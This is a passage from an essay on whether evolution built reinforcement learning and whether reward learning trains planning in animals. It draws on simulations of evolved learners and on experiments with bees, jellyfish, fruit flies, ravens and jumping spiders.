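Borgstede and Eggert say they can derive several known findings about learning from this law. One is matching, in which animals divide their time between options roughly in proportion to the rewards each one gives. Another is blocking, in which an animal that already has a reliable signal of reward learns little about a second signal presented with it. The law describes overall amounts of behaviour and does not specify what happens in the brain. Borgstede and Anselme (2024) have since used training data from a published pigeon experiment to work out how strongly selection acted on different components of behaviour. This shows that researchers can apply the model to real animals, but the model is mostly a way of measuring reinforcement,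 and a different theory of how pigeons learn could fit the same measurements.

β is the most informative part because it connects reinforcement to evolution by more than analogy. In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, Borgstede argues that the reward value of spending a little more time on an activity equals the expected effect of that extra time on fitness. He assumes that the animal is in the kind of environment to which natural selection has adapted it. In other environments, reward value and the effect on fitness can differ, as in Skinner's example of unhealthy food. The model is consistent with the claim that reinforcement evolved, but it is not evidence for that claim because it defines rewards as predictors of fitness.

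### Selection inside a living brain

Cross's rule just adjusts a few probabilities, so none of this requires anything in the animal's brain to reproduce. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) considers whether patterns in the brain might literally copy themselves, vary and compete during a single lifetime.

The idea goes back to Gerald Edelman, who helped establish that the immune system learns by selection and then suggested that the brain does too. Few researchers took up his theory, known as neural Darwinism. Hamidi and Deacon rely more on a newer version by Eörs Szathmáry and his colleagues, in which patterns of activity can replicate without cells or connections multiplying. In one model they describe, by Czégel and colleagues (2021), many small networks each produce a sequence of activity, and a fixed code translates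 each sequence into a candidate solution to a problem. Sequences that encode better solutions then spread to neighbouring networks.

Hamidi and Deacon's evidence comes mainly from models and analogies. They cite work showing that evolution is mathematically similar to a method of estimating probabilities that keeps a population of guesses and copies the better ones. They also cite arguments that known rules for strengthening and weakening synapses could do the copying. Their only behavioural evidence is that people working on a hard problem often make no progress for a long time and then advance suddenly, much as some species stay the same for long periods and then change fast. But someone methodically working through a list of possibilities could show the same pattern, so it is weak evidence of copying. Hamidi and Deacon call the mechanisms "admittedly hypothetical".

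If such patterns did exist, they could belong to either reinforcement or planning. For a pattern that stood for a sequence of movements, the process would be a form of reinforcement if the movements had to earn a reward before the pattern spread, and planning if a world model scored them first. Hamidi and Deacon add that a pattern might even stand for a reward function, the rule that determines what the animal finds rewarding. Selection within the brain would then set the criterion for reinforcement, which people usually attribute to evolution. They accept that looking ahead through a model is quick and efficient when the model is accurate and solutions are easy to check, and they suggest that selection could work alongside it. This is close to the co-equal view, but it is a proposal about what brains could do.

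### If the theories are so alike, do they fail together?

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini agree that the theories of natural selection and operant conditioning are "virtually identical", and use the similarity to argue against both. Each theory has a population, either of organisms or of one animal's tendencies to respond to things around it, along with a random source of variants and a filter. Both processes are gradual and can get stuck on a variant that is merely good enough, because neither can go through a worse variant to reach a better one.

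Both processes are also local, meaning that only events that actually happen to the creature can affect them. A river that will dry up next week doesn't affect any animal's fitness today, and an experimenter's plan to change the rewards on Tuesday doesn't affect Monday's habits. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini then ask why everyone still believes Darwin when hardly anyone still believes Skinner. They accept that species share ancestors but deny that natural selection explains how species came to differ.

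Their own reason for rejecting Skinner does not apply to Darwin. They point out that people who think about cheating on their taxes may imagine going to prison and decide against it, so an event that never happens can affect what they do. Learning in creatures with minds is therefore not always local, but evolution is, and they say that Darwin was right to leave minds out of it. Skinner's theory fails because of this difference, so its failure gives no reason to doubt natural selection.

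They also argue that Skinner's laws of conditioning at least specify how the filter works, while Darwin's theory has nothing comparable, so they call Skinner's theory false and Darwin's empty. But Skinner's filter is less well specified than they suggest. Borgstede repeats an old complaint that, outside the laboratory, people often identify a reinforcer only after seeing which behaviour increased, which makes the law of effect true by definition. "The fittest survive" has the same problem if survival is the only sign of fitness. Researchers can avoid the problem in both cases by measuring the cause separately. A biologist can record how giraffes with long necks feed, survive and breed, and a psychologist can establish that a rat works for food before using food to train it on something new.

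Skinner's theory does not explain all learning, but model-free learning, which is local, can still be the right account of part of it. Planning is not local, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument does not show whether reward trained planning or natural selection produced it directly.

### A shared equation and the training test

Borgstede attributes a simpler objection to the behaviour analyst José Burgos, who thinks that psychologists can connect learning to evolution without relying on the likeness between them. They need only say that natural selection shaped the mechanisms of learning, whether or not those mechanisms themselves work by selection. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, hold both that natural selection shaped learning and that learning is itself a kind of selection. They compare natural selection to a sieve that selected a second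 sieve, which sorts behaviour during an animal's life. As evidence they cite an experiment on mice without the gene CACNA1C. These mice relied more than normal mice on where they had last found food, and less on signals that showed where it was. The result suggests that genes affect how a mouse learns, as they must if natural selection is to shape learning, but it does not help to decide whether learning is itself a kind of selection.

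*Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* defends Borgstede and Eggert's model on the grounds that it both treats reinforcement as a form of selection and ties rewards to fitness. That is a fair reply to Burgos, but it depends on the tie to fitness, because the equation by itself would fit almost anything. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends the equation to culture, reinforcement and even evaporation, so two processes can share it without either having produced the other. In evaporation, fast-moving molecules are more likely to escape from the surface of a liquid, so high energy goes with low "fitness", the average energy of the remaining molecules falls, and the liquid cools.

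The Price equation is relevant to whether reinforcement trains planning only if the variants are features of the planner itself, such as how many steps ahead it looks or which options it considers first. Even then, the equation would fit equally well whether reward made the better features more common within an animal's lifetime, as Dennett once suggested, or natural selection did so over generations.

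## Simulated evolution of reward-driven learners

Researchers can evolve simple learners in computer simulations for hundreds of generations to test whether selection for food or survival alone produces learning from reward. These simulations bear on the link from evolution to reinforcement learning, where one level of optimisation is most plausibly nested inside another.

### Bees that inherit a learning rule

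In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) bred simulated bumblebees that fed from blue and yellow flowers. Each bee lived for 100 trials, and on every trial it flew down towards the flowers, landed, and drank any nectar it found. Its fitness was the average amount of nectar it drank per trial.

Each bee had 28 genes. Fifteen set up its brain at birth, including which connections existed and how strong they were. The other 13 determined how experience would change those connections. The simulation ran for 500 generations of 100 bees each, and bees that gathered more nectar were more likely to become parents. Offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' genes, with some random mutations, but none of what their parents had learned.

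Every flower of one colour held 0.7 microlitres of nectar, while a fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest were empty. The better colour varied at random from one generation to the next, and the two colours swapped contents at some point in the middle half of each bee's life, so an inherited preference for one colour would not have helped.

Learning evolved in five of the ten runs. In all ten, the bees first evolved to avoid landing on bare ground. In the successful runs, fitness then jumped again when eight genes reached the right settings at almost the same time. Bees missing only one or two of these settings were still unsuccessful.

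The successful bees learned only on landing. The strength W of the connection for a colour came to represent the nectar that the bee expected from it. After a visit to that colour, W changed by

ΔW = η[(C − A)(R − W) + (D − B)]

R is the nectar found, η is the learning rate, and A, B, C and D are inherited numbers. R − W is a prediction error, so the first part of the rule is the model-free correction, with no next-state term because the trial ends at the flower. A evolved to be strongly negative, which made C − A positive, so a flower with more nectar than expected raised W. The connection for the other colour also changed, by η[C(R − W) + D]. A positive D strengthened the connection for the unvisited colour slightly at every landing, so the bee eventually tried that colour again, while a negative D tended to keep the bee on the colour it already knew.

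The evolved learning rate was high, at about 0.8. This suits a world that may change at any moment, but it also led to behaviour that nobody had selected for. Niv and colleagues gave the evolved bees a choice between a colour that always held 0.5 microlitres and one that held 1 microlitre in half its flowers. The bees preferred the steady colour, although the averages were equal. The first part of the rule alone, with a learning rate of 0.8, illustrates why. A bee that expects 1 microlitre from the variable colour and finds an empty flower lowers its expectation to 0.2. It then goes to the steady colour and keeps this low estimate, because it no longer visits the flowers that could correct it.

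Real bumblebees showed a similar aversion to risk in an earlier experiment, making about 85 per cent of their visits to the steady colour. The usual explanation is that each extra drop of nectar is worth less to the animal than the one before. The simulated bees had no such preference built in, and they avoided risk even when their ancestors had met only steady flowers.

The bees also matched probabilities. When one colour gave nectar on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 40 per cent, they visited the two in a ratio of nearly two to one. That yields about 0.67 microlitres per visit, while always choosing the better colour would average 0.8. Selection for nectar collection had therefore produced a learner that collected less than it could have in conditions its ancestors had not faced.

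Keasar, Rashkovich and colleagues (2002), in *Bees in two-armed bandit situations*, found that real bees' choices also followed the ratio of rewards they had experienced, and that a simple prediction-error rule reproduced the main trends. However, they thought the bees were using long-term memory. With a learning rate of 0.8, rewards from more than three visits ago have almost no effect, so the simulation may reproduce the bees' behaviour partly for the wrong reason.

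The researchers supplied the general plan of the brain, which came from an earlier model of bee foraging, and the general form of the learning rule. Selection determined the connections, the numbers in the rule and the conditions under which the rule applied. Even with this much supplied, no learning evolved in thousands of generations when both colours were variable. Niv and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation by Unemi and colleagues, in which learning evolved only when the environment changed faster than the generations did. Still, the simulated bees pass the training test in the direction that the nested view needs, because selection tuned reinforcement learning, which then tuned behaviour within a lifetime.

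### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

In the bee simulation, nectar was both the reward and the measure of fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the two. They gave a standard model-free learner thousands of different reward functions in turn and measured the fitness it achieved with each.

In one of their environments, the learner lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners change from one lifetime to the next. Each meal adds one to the learner's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty learner can't eat, and after a drink, thirst has a one in ten chance of returning at each step.

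The best of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried penalises thirst, although the obvious one would reward eating and ignore thirst. It gives the learner a large positive reward for having just eaten, whether or not it is thirsty. A hungry learner gets −0.05 for each step on which it is also thirsty, but only −0.01 when it isn't, so the penalty for thirst is 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty, but if the penalty was too large, the learner drank so much that it didn't eat often enough.

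Drinking needs a separate reward because the learner is limited. If only eating is rewarded, the learner has to discover that a drink in one corner makes a meal possible many steps later in another, and credit for the meal has to pass back through all the squares between them. If thirst is also penalised, the learner gets immediate feedback that drinking was worthwhile. Singh and colleagues explain in a later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that a learner with enough time, a stable environment and a full view of its situation could do as well as possible with fitness as its only reward. Real animals are not guaranteed any of these conditions.

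Other environments produced something like curiosity. In one, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the learner's life. The best reward function penalised a hungry learner slightly less for opening a box than for doing anything else. The learner therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and had practised by the time food appeared. Unlike the behaviourists' curiosity drive, this reward is a number in the program, and changing it changes how much the learner eats.

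The researchers searched a list of reward functions, and nothing reproduced or mutated, so these were not strictly simulations of evolution. They show which rewards selection would favour if evolution could produce them.

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated populations of reproducing organisms that inherited a way of evaluating situations and learned actions that led to situations they evaluated highly. There was no outside teacher, so a lineage that inherited a bad evaluation would learn the wrong actions and tend to die out. Populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. In terms of the four tests, evolution supplied the criterion that reinforcement learning pursued, and learning could work against survival when the inherited evaluation was wrong.

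### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also influence evolution, although nothing an animal learns enters its genes. In the Baldwin effect, behaviour that ancestors had to learn can become innate in their descendants, because the ancestors who learned it most easily had the most offspring.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed how this might work with an extreme example. Each organism has 20 genes, and each gene controls one connection in its brain. Only one combination of the 20 connections is useful. If every gene switches its connection on or off, there are just over a million combinations, and an organism with 19 correct settings has no advantage over one with none. Selection can't favour any organism until one happens to have all 20, and mating would probably break up that combination in the next generation.

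Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed a gene to leave its connection open. During its life, an organism tries random settings for its open connections until it finds the useful combination, and the sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it has. An organism with even one gene fixed wrongly never succeeds. One with ten correct genes and ten open ones has 1,024 possible combinations, so with 1,000 trials it has about a 62 per cent chance of success. One with 15 correct and five open has only 32 combinations, and will usually succeed within a few dozen trials.

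Learning makes each additional correct gene helpful. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes this as giving value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless until complete. Correct genes then spread at the expense of open ones, so later generations are born with more correct genes.

The advantage shrinks as the population approaches the full combination. With two connections open, an organism needs four guesses on average, and with one open it needs two, so fixing the last few brings little benefit. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation showed that selection readily favours the ability to learn, not that learned behaviour becomes innate. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, considered the learning in the model impoverished. It is much simpler than reinforcement learning,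 because the organism guesses blindly and learns nothing from a near miss.

Too much learning can also slow evolution down. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks that learned to recognise patterns, and found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. This makes sense, because individuals with good genes score no higher than those with bad ones if they can all learn the task perfectly.

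The environment also has to stay the same for learned behaviour to become innate. Hinton and Nowlan's useful combination never changes, so selection can gradually replace guessing with inheritance. In the bees' world the better colour changed within each lifetime, so selection could make only the learning rule innate.

Learning changes which genes have an advantage, and so changes the course of evolution. But it doesn't build or tune the process of selection, which still works by unequal reproduction and still has reproduction as its criterion. Evolution does build the learner, so the two processes influence each other, but only evolution trains the other. Learning therefore remains nested inside evolution.

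### Adaptations and the outer check

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in 1992 that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. On this view, an animal uses its inherited features whether or not they still help, as in Skinner's example of unhealthy food.

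A chess program executes instructions, but it makes sense to describe it as trying to win because it calculates how good each position is and compares moves on that basis. The learner in the world of food and water calculates future reward rather than fitness, and that reward includes a penalty for thirst that has no direct connection with fitness. This difference weakens the objection that executing adaptations could be how organisms maximise fitness, just as executing instructions is how the program tries to win. Describing organisms as maximising fitness gives the same predictions as describing them as executing adaptations, as long as the environment resembles the one that shaped the rewards. Once it no longer does, the adaptations are the better guide to behaviour.

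Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that an animal with a single desire for descendants would be hard to evolve, partly because evolution can't redesign a whole brain at once. Long before there were people, it had built brains with reward signals for things like fatty food. Brains that later became capable of more general planning used it to get those existing rewards, which he calls "a relatively simple hack" compared with starting again.

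The experiments on reward functions suggest another reason why evolution did not make fitness the only reward. Even if it could easily have done so, a limited learner would often have done worse with that reward. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that wanting descendants would be the best motive for someone who fully understood how the world works, but that anyone else does better by also valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

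This leaves animals pursuing stand-ins for fitness, which can be wrong. The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the arrangement as two levels of optimisation. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it responds to outcomes that matter, such as death or reproduction. The inner level learns quickly from much more information but may pursue the wrong thing. The outer level trains the inner one and limits how far wrong it can go.

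Gwern compares evolution to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and can't tell which ones mattered. The only general solution is to run many businesses differently and see which survive. A brain can use far more feedback, and can plan for events that happen once in a lifetime or for descendants it will never see.

Selection, the outer check, never corrects an individual. A bee born with A positive instead of negative could lower its expectations after finding plenty of nectar, and might do so all its life. Selection acts only when that bee leaves fewer offspring, so it is too slow to correct errors that arise from a recent change in the environment.

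Gwern's account supports nesting between evolution and processes inside the brain, but it does not separate reinforcement from planning. His examples of inner mechanisms include both neural networks that learn and linear programming, a mathematical method of finding the best plan. Both could belong to the inner level, with evolution as an outer check on each.

### Could evolution have built planning directly?

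The co-equal view is right only if evolution produced planning without reinforcement as an intermediate trainer. An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows part of what this would involve. They replaced the model-free learner with a planner, which learned a world model from experience and used it to calculate the best course of action at every step. The planner lived for 10,000 steps in a small world of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the planner ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The planner could see a worm only when they were on the same square.

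With a reward only for eating, the planner ate an average of about one worm in its life. Its model could not represent where it had already looked, so it kept expecting food where it had once found some and got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave a small reward for eating and a much larger one for doing things the planner had not done recently. With this reward function, the planner searched the corridors systematically and ate about 409 worms.

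In this experiment, an outer search improved a planner by changing what the planner valued, with no model-free learning in between. Planning can therefore get its criterion directly from a process like evolution, as Dennett's crawling baby gets its fear of heights. But the researchers wrote the planner, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection could have built one.

Planning may be difficult to evolve. The simulated bees needed eight genes to be right before learning helped, and half the runs never reached that point. A planner needs a world model and ways to run it forward, score the results, and use the scores to control action. If none of these helps without the others, selection faces the same problem as in Hinton and Nowlan's example. On Yudkowsky's account the problem is smaller, because brains had rewards to score results before they had general planning. A world model could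 also have been useful earlier for other purposes, such as finding the way home.

Planning could also have evolved through the Baldwin effect, though this is speculative. Early animals may have inherited some parts of a planner and learned the rest through reward. The inherited parts would have been useful before the planner was complete, and selection could have added the missing parts over many generations. Descendants would then be born able to plan, without the reinforcement that trained planning in their ancestors. In that case, the co-equal view would describe animals alive today, even though planning evolved as the nested view describes.

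A simulation could separate these possibilities by giving each organism some genes for reward learning and others for a planner. In one set of runs, reward during life could alter the planner, and in another it could alter only the stored values of actions. If planning evolved equally well in both, it would not need to be trained by reinforcement, at least in that simulated world. If it evolved only in the first, the experimenter could then switch off reward learning from birth in the final generation and test whether those organisms could still plan.

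## Which animals learn from reward and which plan

If evolution produced reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning then produced planning, every living species that plans should also learn from reward, and some should learn from reward without being able to plan.

In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith compares species to test how well Dennett's tower fits them. He calls a series of abilities tower-like if each one always evolves before the next and animals keep it afterwards, so only animals with the earlier abilities have the later ones. The claim that abilities form a tower is weaker than the claim that one process trains another, but the nested view would be hard to defend if it were false.

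### Learning without trial and error

Godfrey-Smith adds a step that Dennett left out. He places animals capable of classical (Pavlovian) conditioning between those that only inherit their behaviour and those that learn from reward. Such an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs, for example, began to salivate at a bell that regularly came before food. The food came whatever the dogs did, so they didn't have to try anything out. Even an animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad could learn this way. If a shadow usually came before a predator's bite, the animal could start to withdraw at the shadow, using a response it was born with.

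A very simple circuit can learn to associate a bell with food. Suppose that one neuron responds to food and another to the bell, and that both connect to a third, which starts salivation. At first only the food neuron can make the third one fire. When the bell and food come together, the bell neuron is active when the third neuron fires, which strengthens the connection between those two until the bell alone can start salivation. Reinforcement needs more than this, because the brain must register what followed an action and then make that action more or less likely.

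Classical conditioning alone could not teach a rat to press a lever. If the rat pressed it by accident and food followed, it would learn to expect food whenever the lever went down, but nothing would lead it to press again.

To find out which animals can learn in each way, Godfrey-Smith relied on a 2013 survey of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Researchers had found classical conditioning in almost all bilaterians, the large group of animals with a left and a right side, which includes insects, worms, molluscs and vertebrates. The few exceptions included barnacles, millipedes and sea squirts. Even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can do it. Researchers had reported learning from reward, or reinforcement, in bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs, but not in spiders, wasps or any worm. Every group reported to have reinforcement also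 had classical conditioning.

A blank in a survey like this can mean that nobody looked, that the experimenters used the wrong stimuli, or that they never published a negative result. Godfrey-Smith provisionally treats a blank as evidence of absence in heavily studied animals such as *C. elegans*. For other animals, he only works out what would follow if the ability were really absent. In that case, reinforcement learning would probably have evolved several times, in animals that already had classical conditioning.

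This order fits poorly with Dennett's view that each floor of the tower repeats the same process of variation and selection, because, according to Godfrey-Smith, the first kind of learning to evolve did not work by selection.

The order in which classical conditioning and learning from reward evolved may also matter for planning. A dog that has learned that food follows a bell has stored a small piece of a world model, although it did nothing to earn the food. If classical conditioning came first, animals were recording which events follow which before they could learn from reward, and planning could have grown out of those records. This kind of learning can be sophisticated. In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime flavours, and some of them later got lime without the sugar. Without tasting orange again, those rats came to prefer it more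 strongly than did rats whose lime had still been sweet, as if they had worked out that the sugar came with the orange.

### Several branches beyond reinforcement

Godfrey-Smith doubts that there is a single next step after reinforcement. He describes several further abilities, which different animals seem to have in different combinations.

| Ability | What the animal can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
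| Abstraction | Learn a relation such as "larger than" and apply it to new objects | Bees do this |
| Causal reasoning | See the wind shake fruit from a branch and realise that it could shake the branch itself | Two-year-old children passed a similar test, but New Caledonian crows failed it |
| Imitation | Copy what another animal has learned by trial and error | Stingrays and red-footed tortoises do this, and octopuses may |
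| Mapping | Use a stored layout to find its way | Rats and honeybees do this, and octopuses may |

Godfrey-Smith suggests that planning builds on one or more of these abilities. He counts an animal as a planner only if it forecasts results and judges them. He thinks Dennett's broader Popperian category sets the standard too low, since classical conditioning is enough to meet it. By the higher standard, people are planners, and some other mammals and birds may be. He accepts, however, that researchers might discover a single innovation behind several of these abilities, which would make the upper part of the scheme more like a tower.

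### A jellyfish that learns from collisions

The 2013 survey reported reinforcement only in bilaterians. Godfrey-Smith wrote in a note that box jellyfish were usually considered the most sophisticated animals outside that group, and that he did not know whether anyone had tested them for it. Jan Bielecki and his colleagues published such a test in 2023.

The Caribbean box jellyfish is about a centimetre across and hunts among mangrove roots, which can damage its soft body. It has no central brain, but has four sensory structures called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) explains that the animal judges its distance from a root by how dark the root looks against the water. Rain, algae and waves change the relation between darkness and distance from day to day, so an inherited answer would often be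 wrong, as it was for the simulated bees.

Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* describes how researchers put jellyfish in tanks with different walls for 7.5 minutes. Black and white stripes looked like nearby roots, and the jellyfish avoided them from the start. In plain grey tanks, they bumped into the walls throughout. Grey and white stripes looked like distant roots, so the jellyfish swam into them at first, but learned to keep away after three to five bumps.

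Bielecki and his colleagues call this operant conditioning. In *Associative learning*, a commentary published with the study, Cheng (2023) agrees that it shows an animal of this group learning to do something for a desired outcome. Cheng also co-wrote the 2013 survey.

But the result could also be classical conditioning. Box jellyfish already turn away from obstacles by pulsing faster and contracting the bell unevenly, as *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes. The bumps may have taught them to respond the same way to the grey stripes, as food taught Pavlov's dogs to salivate at a sound.

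A second experiment makes this more likely. The researchers removed rhopalia from the animals and paired a visual stimulus with a weak electric pulse that simulated a collision. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that the rhopalia learned in five training sessions, but not when the two stimuli came separately. An isolated rhopalium can't swim away, so nothing it did could have prevented the pulse. It learned from the pairing alone, which is characteristic of classical conditioning.

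The researchers could test for reinforcement by giving one jellyfish a bump whenever another hit a wall, whatever the first was doing. If the first learned less than the second, whose own turns prevented collisions, the consequences of turning would have affected learning. Scientists outside the project told Scientific American they wanted other tests, such as whether the jellyfish stop avoiding the stripes once these no longer lead to bumps, and how long they remember.

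The ancestors of jellyfish and bilaterians may have separated 650 or 700 million years ago. If jellyfish do learn by reinforcement, either reinforcement learning is older than that split or it evolved separately in their lineage. Neither possibility would overturn Godfrey-Smith's order, because only an animal that learns by reinforcement but not by classical conditioning would do that.

### What a fly learns about itself

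The neurobiologist Björn Brembs has pointed out that the same ambiguity affects most experiments on reward. A rat that presses a lever more often may have learned that pressing produces food, or that the experience of pressing predicts food, as a bell can.

Brembs's work on fruit flies separates learning about one's own actions from learning about the world. *PKC in motorneurons underlies self-learning, a form of motor learning in Drosophila* (Colomb and Brembs, 2016) describes a fly tethered to a meter that measures its attempts to turn. The fly's surroundings look the same in every direction, and an infrared laser punishes it whenever it tries to turn, say, left. Nothing outside the fly signals the punishment, so it can learn only about its own behaviour. It learns to turn right instead, which Colomb and Brembs call self-learning.

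Self-learning depends on the enzyme protein kinase C and on dFoxP, a protein that regulates genes. Earlier work had shown that other forms of learning in flies need neither, so by the removal test self-learning is distinct from them. Colomb and Brembs compare it to learning a motor skill, such as birdsong. It is a very pure form of reinforcement learning and requires no forecast.

A follow-up, *Wings of Change*, reports that blocking the enzyme only in the neurons of adult flies eliminated self-learning. Flies learned normally if the enzyme was also blocked during development, probably because their nervous systems had compensated. The same could happen in an experiment that blocked reward learning from birth to test whether planning needs it. An animal that still learned to plan might have developed another way of learning from reward, so the experimenters would have to check that reward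 learning was still blocked.

### Ravens, tools and tokens

If ravens can plan, planning has probably evolved more than once, because birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago and monkeys have failed planning tests that great apes passed. Earlier evidence came from jays, which store food where they will need it the next morning, but critics suspected a specialised instinct for storing food. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore tested ravens on two tasks they do not perform in the wild.

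Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In one task, they learned to open a box of food by dropping in a stone. In the other, they learned to exchange a token for food, with 35 training trials. They then saw the box when they had no stone, or met the experimenter when they had no token. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose between the useful object and three useless ones, and 15 minutes after that they could use it.

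The ravens chose the token 143 times out of 144 and later exchanged 78 per cent of those tokens. They chose the stone and used it successfully in 79 per cent of trials, even counting those in which one bird had invented a way to open the box without it. With a 17-hour delay, success rose to 89 per cent for the stone and 96 per cent for the token.

Kabadayi and Osvath had three reasons to call this planning. The ravens chose the right object on all eight first trials, before they could have learned from the consequences. When the tray also held a small piece of food, they chose the stone or token over the food about 73 per cent of the time, although they always took the food when neither object was available. When they could use the object immediately, they chose it every time. If they had liked the object for itself, a delay should have made no difference.

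Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learner that makes no forecasts. It stores a value v for each action in each situation and a value w for each situation. After an action leads to a new situation, both values change:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new situation and w′ is its learned value. The first equation is the model-free rule in different notation, with the discount γ set to 1. The second equation lets value pass backwards along a chain of events.

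Lind set the learning rate α at 0.2 and the value of the food at 6. When a simulated raven first hands over a token and gets food, facing the experimenter gains a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the raven picks up a token and meets the experimenter, the token gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. If all 35 training trials succeed, picking up the token is eventually worth almost 6, ignoring the small cost Lind gave each action. The small piece of food is worth only 2, so the raven usually prefers the token. It prefers the token because the token itself has become valuable, and it has no idea of a future exchange.

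This explains the good first trials, since training gave the objects their value before the test began. The simulation also reproduced the drop in performance when the small food was present and the nearly perfect score without a delay. Lind points out that without a delay every correct choice could be rewarded at once, and that this experiment came last, when the ravens had had the most practice. The model also matched the lower scores of orangutans and bonobos, which had less training, in an earlier experiment. When Lind removed the values of situations from the model, the simulated animals failed to learn the right choice and took the small food more and more often, so chained reinforcement can explain the results but the simplest kind of habit can't.

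Lind's model doesn't match the ravens' behaviour perfectly. It did worse than the real birds with the stone, partly because the stone had far fewer training trials. After eight successful trials, the model values picking up the stone at only about 3. Lind suggests that the ravens also had a lifetime of experience with objects, which the simulation left out. With the token, the real ravens chose the small food more often than the simulated ones did. This isn't evidence of planning either, because a planner that preferred the later food would have had little reason to choose the small one.

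Some ape researchers acknowledge the same doubt. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans could keep an object and exchange it later, but adds that they may have picked the object because training had so often rewarded them for doing so. Devaluing the reward after training, as experimenters have done with rats, would better distinguish planning from reward learning. The jays remain harder to explain by chained learning. They can store food for a hunger they don't yet feel, and Lind says his model doesn't yet cover this because it doesn't include hunger.

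### Spiders that take the long way round

Ravens learn from reward, so even if they also plan, they cannot contradict the view that planning is a level built on reinforcement learning. Spiders might contradict it, particularly *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, often by an indirect route. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which *Portia* stood on a tower and could see two displays, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with dead leaves. A separate path led to each. The tower and paths stood in a pan of water, which *Portia* avoids, so the spider had to climb down and walk away from the lures to reach the path that led to them.

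*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar experiment, in which spiders from 15 spider-eating species could no longer see or smell the prey once they had climbed down. Most took the correct path, and the result was statistically significant for every species. In a comparable test described in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, octopuses saw food behind a barrier, entered a corridor from which they could not see it, and chose the correct exit about three times out of four.

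These animals act on something they no longer perceive, but they may not be forecasting a whole route. A spider could trace the path with its eyes from the prey back to the start of the path, then remember only that spot. Spiders climbing down the tower did seem intent on the start of the correct path. Even so, the spider would be choosing that spot because the path from it leads to the prey, which is closer to planning than picking up a token that training has made attractive.

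The 2013 survey had no reports of reinforcement in spiders, but that is weak evidence that they can't learn from reward. If *Portia* can't, it would be an exception to the tower, because it plans, at least in a limited way. A single experiment in which *Portia* learned from reward would rule this out.

### Where planning pays

Planning might occur in only some lineages because it is useful only in some habitats. Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested this in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* by simulating an animal that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased it. In one version, the prey planned by imagining up to 5,000 future states before each move. In the other, it used habit, choosing a path that had worked before and following it to the end.

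In open water, planning became more useful the further the prey could see, but habit still did about as well. The prey's best strategy was usually to keep to the edges, which it could do by habit. On land, planning was clearly better with a moderate number of obstacles, in patchy landscapes like savanna, where the prey could hide or double back depending on what the predator did. With few obstacles or very many, habit again did as well as planning. Planning also lost its advantage in patchy landscapes when the prey could see only a few squares ahead.

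Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land, which began about 380 million years ago, favoured planning because animals can see about 100 times further in air than in water. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that most things a fish can see are already within striking distance, so reacting fast is more useful than thinking carefully. But seeing far on land can't be enough, because many reptiles can do so and there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver think that larger or warmer brains may also be necessary.

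The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of planning over reinforcement. Its habits were whole paths that the prey followed regardless of where the predator went. A model-free learner could instead store a value for each combination of its own position and the predator's, and so react to the predator without forecasting anything. The planner also had an accurate map and an accurate model of how the predator behaved. The researchers took the first set of habits from the planner's successful escapes rather than from trial and error, so planning supplied the habits, which is the reverse of what the nested view requires.

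Mugan and MacIver also tried prey that used habit in cramped places and planned when they entered more open ones. In patchy landscapes, these prey survived about as often as prey that planned all the time. Selection could therefore favour keeping both methods, however they first arose.

### Order of appearance and training

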